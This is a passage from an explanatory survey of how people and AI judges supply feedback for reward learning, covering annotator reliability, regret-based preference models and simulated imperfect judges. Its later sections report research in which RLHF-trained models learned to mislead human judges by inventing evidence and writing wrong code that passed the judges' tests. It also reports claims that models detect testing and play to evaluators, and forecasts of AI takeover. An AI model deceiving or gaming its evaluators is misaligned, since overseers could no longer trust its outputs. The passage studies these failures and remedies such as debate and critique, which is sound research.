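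AI judges were already used for open-ended tasks in 2023, when GPT-4 rather than people compared the answers in two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar. This improved on careless human work, according to Wang and colleagues in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, but the data could be no better than GPT-4's judgement, and GPT-4 tended to favour its own answers. In the 2024 tests on RewardBench, a newer version of GPT-4 scored 86.7 as a judge, while the reward model trained on human ratings and preferences scored 94.1. The results with rubrics suggest that this gap had largely closed by 2026 on benchmarks of this kind.

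Weng and colleagues cite 2026 technical reports from two large developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as signs that rubrics, judges that write out their reasoning, and programmed checks now matter in large-scale training. The reports are evidence that these companies use such methods, but they don't establish what share of the feedback still comes from people.

An AI judge also tends to reproduce a consensus, even where people legitimately differ. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could predict the choices of particular people. They collected 4,200 judgements of pairs of chatbot answers from 32 trained annotators, who could choose either answer or neither. Afterwards the annotators watched replays of their sessions and explained their choices aloud. Giving the AI judge up to eight of a person's earlier judgements, with the explanations, improved its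 predictions by as much as 9.9 percentage points.

Records of where each person had clicked and how long they had spent reading were easier to collect, but they often made the predictions worse. Predictions were least accurate for people who disagreed most with the consensus and for people who often chose neither answer, though the second pattern was clearest when people judged helpfulness. An AI judge is therefore least reliable as a substitute for the people whose views a developer would miss by asking only the majority. The four models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

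### What people still supply

Developers now ask people for fewer routine answers and easy comparisons, and for more specialised knowledge. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues recruited more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge scientific answers, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. They could search the internet but not consult a language model. The researchers pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists for such work in 2025, even though these companies had the strongest models.

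These experts' contribution depends on their instructions. The software engineers had to consider whether code worked and whether it was readable and well commented. A reward model trained only on their comparisons chose the correct program just 55% of the time on one benchmark that measured correctness alone. Automatic checks can test correctness, but people still have to judge readability.

People's written explanations have also become more useful than they first appeared. In the 2024 experiments, training a model to write out the annotators' reasons before choosing an answer made it less accurate than training it on the choice alone. A year later, reward models that wrote a critique before giving a score scored about 2 points higher on RM-Bench and 1 point higher on another benchmark than ordinary reward models trained on the same kind of comparisons. They learned by trial and error which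 critiques led to the right choice, instead of copying the annotators' wording. They need more than 100 times as much computing for each judgement, which is a drawback when they are used as a reward during training.

Even when a system uses no human comparisons, people still choose the prompts, decide which qualities a rubric should cover, and decide how much weight to give the rubric, the programmed checks and the overall score. They also notice faults that no criterion covers. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to testers who simply talk to a new model, and would delay a release if they have doubts, even when the measurements look good.

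## What can be done when people cannot compare reliably either?

Choosing the better of two items is often easier than scoring them, but people still choose wrongly or change their minds. Sometimes the items are so close that the answer is partly chance. Sometimes the person answers carefully, but the learner treats the answer as a comparison of something else. Sometimes the person cannot see or check what matters, as with the confusing clips of *Qbert*. Finding out which of these has happened matters because a remedy for one can make another worse.

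### Asking the same person twice

The simplest way to test whether a person's choice was due to chance is to ask them again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to questions they themselves had once asked. One answer drew on personal information about them and the other did not. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

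Someone answering at random would have matched about 41% of the time, not 50%, because participants could also call the answers about the same, which they did in 18% of the main study's judgements. So even the slight preferences were probably more than guesses. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, though, since it rests on 46 and 29 pairs.

A rough calculation shows what 68% implies. Suppose people have a settled preference for each pair, and each answer follows it with probability $p$, independently of the last. Leaving ties aside, two answers agree with probability

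$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

This equals 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8, so one answer in five would go against the person's own preference. Some participants may have changed their minds during the three days, and the calculation counts those changes as errors.

The researchers responded by keeping only the 291 strong preferences out of 821 usable judgements, which meant discarding almost two thirds of the data. Their reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences correctly. They did not report results with the slight preferences included, so it is unknown whether discarding them helped.

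### How many people to ask

Collecting several answers for each pair also reduces random errors. If each answer is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right 90% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 98% of the time.

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured how much several people's judgements help. They took 100 prompts, each with two chatbot answers, and had about nine people rate every answer from 1 to 100. Some people read the answers and others heard a computer voice speak the same words. The researchers calculated a reliability coefficient, which is 1 if ratings reflect only differences between the answers and 0 if they reflect only differences between raters and chance. If one person's ratings have reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ people's ratings has reliability

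$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

A single reader's ratings had a reliability of only 0.24, and a single listener's 0.31. Averaging the ratings of about nine people raised these to 0.74 and 0.81. By the formula for the reliability of averaged ratings, three readers would reach 0.49, and about 28 would be needed to reach 0.9. These figures are for ratings, so they don't show how many people a designer would need for direct comparisons.

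The same experiment showed that averaging has a limit. Readers and listeners gave the higher average rating to the same answer on 53 of the 100 prompts, barely more than chance. This was partly because many pairs were close, and the two groups agreed more often on pairs with a clear winner. But hearing the answers also shifted preferences, and the size of the shift varied across prompts more than chance would explain. Both groups gave longer answers higher ratings, and the effect was stronger for readers.

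Asking more readers would measure readers' preferences more precisely, but it would give little information about listeners' preferences. A company building a voice assistant should therefore have people listen to the answers instead of reusing judgements of text. Readers and listeners also both favoured the answer they received second. This bias is easier to deal with, because showing each answer first to half the raters cancels it on average.

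### Do people compare results or decisions?

Even a person who always gave the same answer could mislead a learner that misread it. The usual formula for clips assumes that people add up the reward in each clip and tend to choose the larger sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measured this by *regret*, which is how much the behaviour in a clip reduces the best total the learner could still have achieved. If chance plays no part in the task, the regret of a clip is

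$$V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big],$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that the best policy would collect from that situation onwards.

Their example has two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car leaves a safe position and heads for the wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In the other, the car starts out about to crash and escapes with a scrape. With made-up numbers, the two clips compare like this:

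| Clip | Best total from the start | Reward in the clip | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escaping with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

A person who adds up rewards will choose the first clip, because nothing bad has happened yet, but one who judges decisions will choose the second, as most people probably would.

In other cases, the sums don't distinguish a good clip from a bad one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows two short clips from a task where the learner loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. The learner takes two steps the right way in one clip and two steps the wrong way in the other. Both clips collect −2, so the usual formula predicts an even split. But the wrong turn has a regret of 4, because the learner has wasted two steps and needs two more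 to get back. The formula predicts that 98% of people will prefer the clip that goes the right way if regret replaces the sums.

To find out which description fits real people, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Mechanical Turk a delivery game in which a van crosses a grid. Each move costs money, reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep loses 50. The workers learned these values before comparing short clips, so the researchers could calculate the sum and the regret for every clip. After removing people who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

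Guessing 50% every time gives an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69, the usual formula gave 0.62, and regret gave 0.57. A loss of 0.57 means the regret model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the usual formula. Regret therefore fits better, but both models leave much of what people did in this game unexplained.

### What the wrong assumption costs

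Assuming the wrong model does less damage than the car example suggests, at least when chance plays no part. Judging a clip by regret is equivalent to adding $V^*(\text{end}) - V^*(\text{start})$ to its reward, and a potential-based term like this does not change the best policy. In the delivery game, both models led to nearly ideal policies when given a large share of the comparisons. With smaller shares, the regret model did so more often.

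The exception is tasks where an attempt can end early. The usual formula leaves a constant bonus per step undetermined, so the van may learn to drive around forever. Knox and colleagues found that the formula failed catastrophically in such tasks until they added a workaround. They also proved that unlimited comparisons made by regret always identify the best policies, because a constant that changes which actions are best also changes the regret.

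Regret has drawbacks too. The learner has to estimate the best achievable total under every reward function it considers, which takes far more computation than adding up the rewards in a clip. The model also assumes that people can recognise the best decision, which is doubtful for a task they could not do themselves. When luck affects the results, the designer has to decide whether people should compare outcomes or decisions. People comparing outcomes will prefer a clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket to a clip of someone not buying one, while people comparing decisions will prefer the reverse.

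### Changing the question

A designer can ask people to answer in the way the model assumes, instead of finding a model that fits people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. The simplest change was to the wording of the question. One group of nine people saw "Which path do you prefer?", another saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

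Asking about immediate outcomes moved answers towards the sums by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking about decision-making moved them towards regret, but not significantly, perhaps because people already leaned that way. Reward functions learned under either new wording produced nearly ideal policies more often than those learned under the neutral one.

Training people to follow a model had a larger effect, though it helps only if the model is a good one to learn from. With practice and feedback, ten people learned to calculate the sum for each clip and ten learned to calculate the regret. Both groups then followed their model much more closely than an untrained group did. This led to better policies for regret but worse ones for sums, which the researchers attributed to the information that sums leave out.

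In practice, people would have to learn the method on one task and use it on another, because a designer who could already calculate the regret would not need to ask anyone. When other groups moved from the delivery game to a game with a spaceship, training in sums still had a significant effect, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired people out. Untrained people in the spaceship experiment still followed regret more closely than people trained in sums followed sums.

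### Imperfect judges and permission not to choose

A learner can also be wrong about how people err. To test how much this matters, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of simulated judges, each with one weakness:

- One chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so close pairs often go the wrong way.
- One reverses 10% of its answers, however obvious the right answer is.
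- One gives more weight to the end of a clip. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps get about 65% of the weight.
- One says "equal" when the two clips differ by less than a tenth of what the current policy earns on average in a clip of that length.
- One skips the question when neither clip shows anything worth rewarding.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms with these judges, an updated version of the 2017 system and the newer PEBBLE, on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well when the answers were correct, but both often did badly with judges that gave wrong answers. The 2017 team's precaution against random mistakes did not prevent this. Training PEBBLE to treat each answer as 95% certain instead of 100% improved its results only marginally.

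By contrast, letting the judge answer "equal" or skip a question did no harm and sometimes helped. On the hardest task, in which a four-legged robot learned to walk, the robot learned better from either of these judges than from one that always picked the truly better clip. When the judge answers "equal", the learner is trained to give the two clips similar rewards, whereas a forced choice pushes their rewards apart over a trivial difference.

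*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives another reason to let people skip close comparisons. Wu trained reward models on comparisons of chatbot answers after deliberately reversing some of the comparisons. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences changed which answer a small reward model scored higher in 40% of pairs, compared with only 23% when the 30% with the largest differences were reversed. This test is harsher than real life because people rarely get every close pair wrong, but they are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs.

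Wrong answers are also hard to notice afterwards. When Wu reversed a random 10% of the comparisons, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that few developers would investigate.

These results support offering "equal" and "cannot tell" as answers. But the simulated judges knew exactly how close two clips were, while people have to estimate this, and someone who is confidently wrong will not choose "cannot tell".

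### Asking for reasons

A bare choice leaves the learner to work out what the person was looking at. Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, let people explain in their own words. Their task was to teach a simulated robot to cross a corridor to a star without disturbing three people walking there. After each choice between two videos, the method works as follows:

1. The person may type a reason, such as that the robot kept further from people and moved more slowly.
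2. GPT-4 matches the reason to a list of features that the designers drew up (distance to people, distance to the goal, and speed). For each feature mentioned, it records whether the comment was positive or negative and whether the value was high or low.
3. A program finds the part of the preferred video where that feature was highest or lowest.
4. Training raises the predicted reward for parts that drew praise and lowers it for parts that drew criticism, in addition to learning from the choice.

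Twenty people gave 400 choices with optional reasons, and another twenty gave 400 choices alone. The robot trained with reasons reached a reward of just over 0.8, while the other reached about 0.6. In simulation, two robots learned faster from choices with reasons than from twice as many choices without them. But the reasons could not replace the choices. After 200 questions, the running robot Half-Cheetah reached a final reward of 2,378 when trained on both choices and reasons, and 635 when trained on reasons alone.

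Some of this gain may come from the designers' list, which gave the learner three relevant features that the comparison group's learner had to discover. Reasons also take time to type, and people gave one for only 61% of their choices. GPT-4 also made errors. It identified the right features about 86% of the time, correctly judged whether a comment was positive 77% of the time, and found a feature that the person had not mentioned in about 12% of cases.

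People also may not know why they prefer an answer. In another part of Wu's study, 50 people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected and labelled it as their choice. People did not notice 91% of these swaps. One person praised the answer they had rejected, about why Lucifer is called the morning star, as "specific and accurate", although it was wrong.

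The page did not show the two answers together, so participants had to rely on memory and may simply have trusted the page. Some of their explanations still fitted their original choice, which suggests that they had not lost the preference. But a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the person chose for that reason. Holk and colleagues' method is less exposed to this problem because it kept the chosen video on screen and asked people about things they could see in it.

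### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

None of these remedies helps if the judge cannot tell which answer is right. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that people may then give a poor rating to a correct answer they don't understand, or a high rating to a wrong one that looks convincing. Researchers call the problem of supervising a system more capable than oneself *scalable oversight*.

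Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes this worse in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. The researchers trained both with RLHF and asked people to judge the results without telling them which version of a model had produced each one. The judges had three minutes per question, with access to the passage, or ten minutes per program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgments.

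After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the models were hardly more often correct. The judges had become worse at their job:

| Task and source of the reward | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot comparisons | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
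| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 points higher |

Nobody had told the models to deceive. On the questions, the trained model learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. On the programs, it learned to write code that was harder to read and that passed the judges' own tests despite being wrong. The researchers had rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests rather than for human approval, because they had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

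In the first row, the judges were right only 41.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Adding more judges like these makes the result worse. If nine of them voted independently, the majority would be right only about 30% of the time, compared with 98% for nine people who are each right 80% of the time. A "cannot tell" button would not have helped much either, because the judges were often confident in their wrong verdicts.

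More time might have helped the judges find the errors, since the correct answers came from people who had read the same passages without a time limit. It is less clear how far the result applies to current systems, because both models had about 7 billion parameters, and newer models are more often right but also more persuasive. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which patterns in preference data bias the reward and then change a model's behaviour. The GPT-4o update may be an example of this in a real product.

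Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on comparisons, gave a much broader warning in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) called the message "chilling". *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that models can notice when they are being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him opening the first lecture by describing the risk of an AI takeover within three years as "high". Wen and colleagues' results show that training can teach a model to exploit its judges' weaknesses, but they don't show that the model notices when it is being tested. The takeover forecast also depends on many other factors, including how fast AI advances and how developers respond.

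### Giving the judge some help

If judges are misled because they hear only one side, they may do better when somebody argues the other. In a *debate*, two debaters defend opposite answers and a judge decides between them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested this with difficult questions about long stories. The debaters were people who had read the story, while the judges had not read it and saw only the arguments and short quotations. The judges chose correctly 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

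Language models can take the debaters' place. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions of the same kind. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Much of that gain may come from learning something about the story. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, which matters more here because it is the reverse of what happened to Wen and colleagues' judges. A more persuasive debater can make a stronger case for a false answer, but a more persuasive opponent is also better at exposing the flaw.

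A *critique* is a simpler form of help, in which a model points out possible faults and the person checks them. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Critiques suit tasks where a fault is hard to find but easy to confirm. For example, if a program fails on unusual inputs, a critique can name one of those inputs, and the person can run the program on it to check.

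These experiments show that assistance can make judges more accurate, but they used questions whose answers the researchers already knew. The researchers also did not train a model for long against the assisted judges, the step that made Wen and colleagues' models misleading. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but does not give any single current approach a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.
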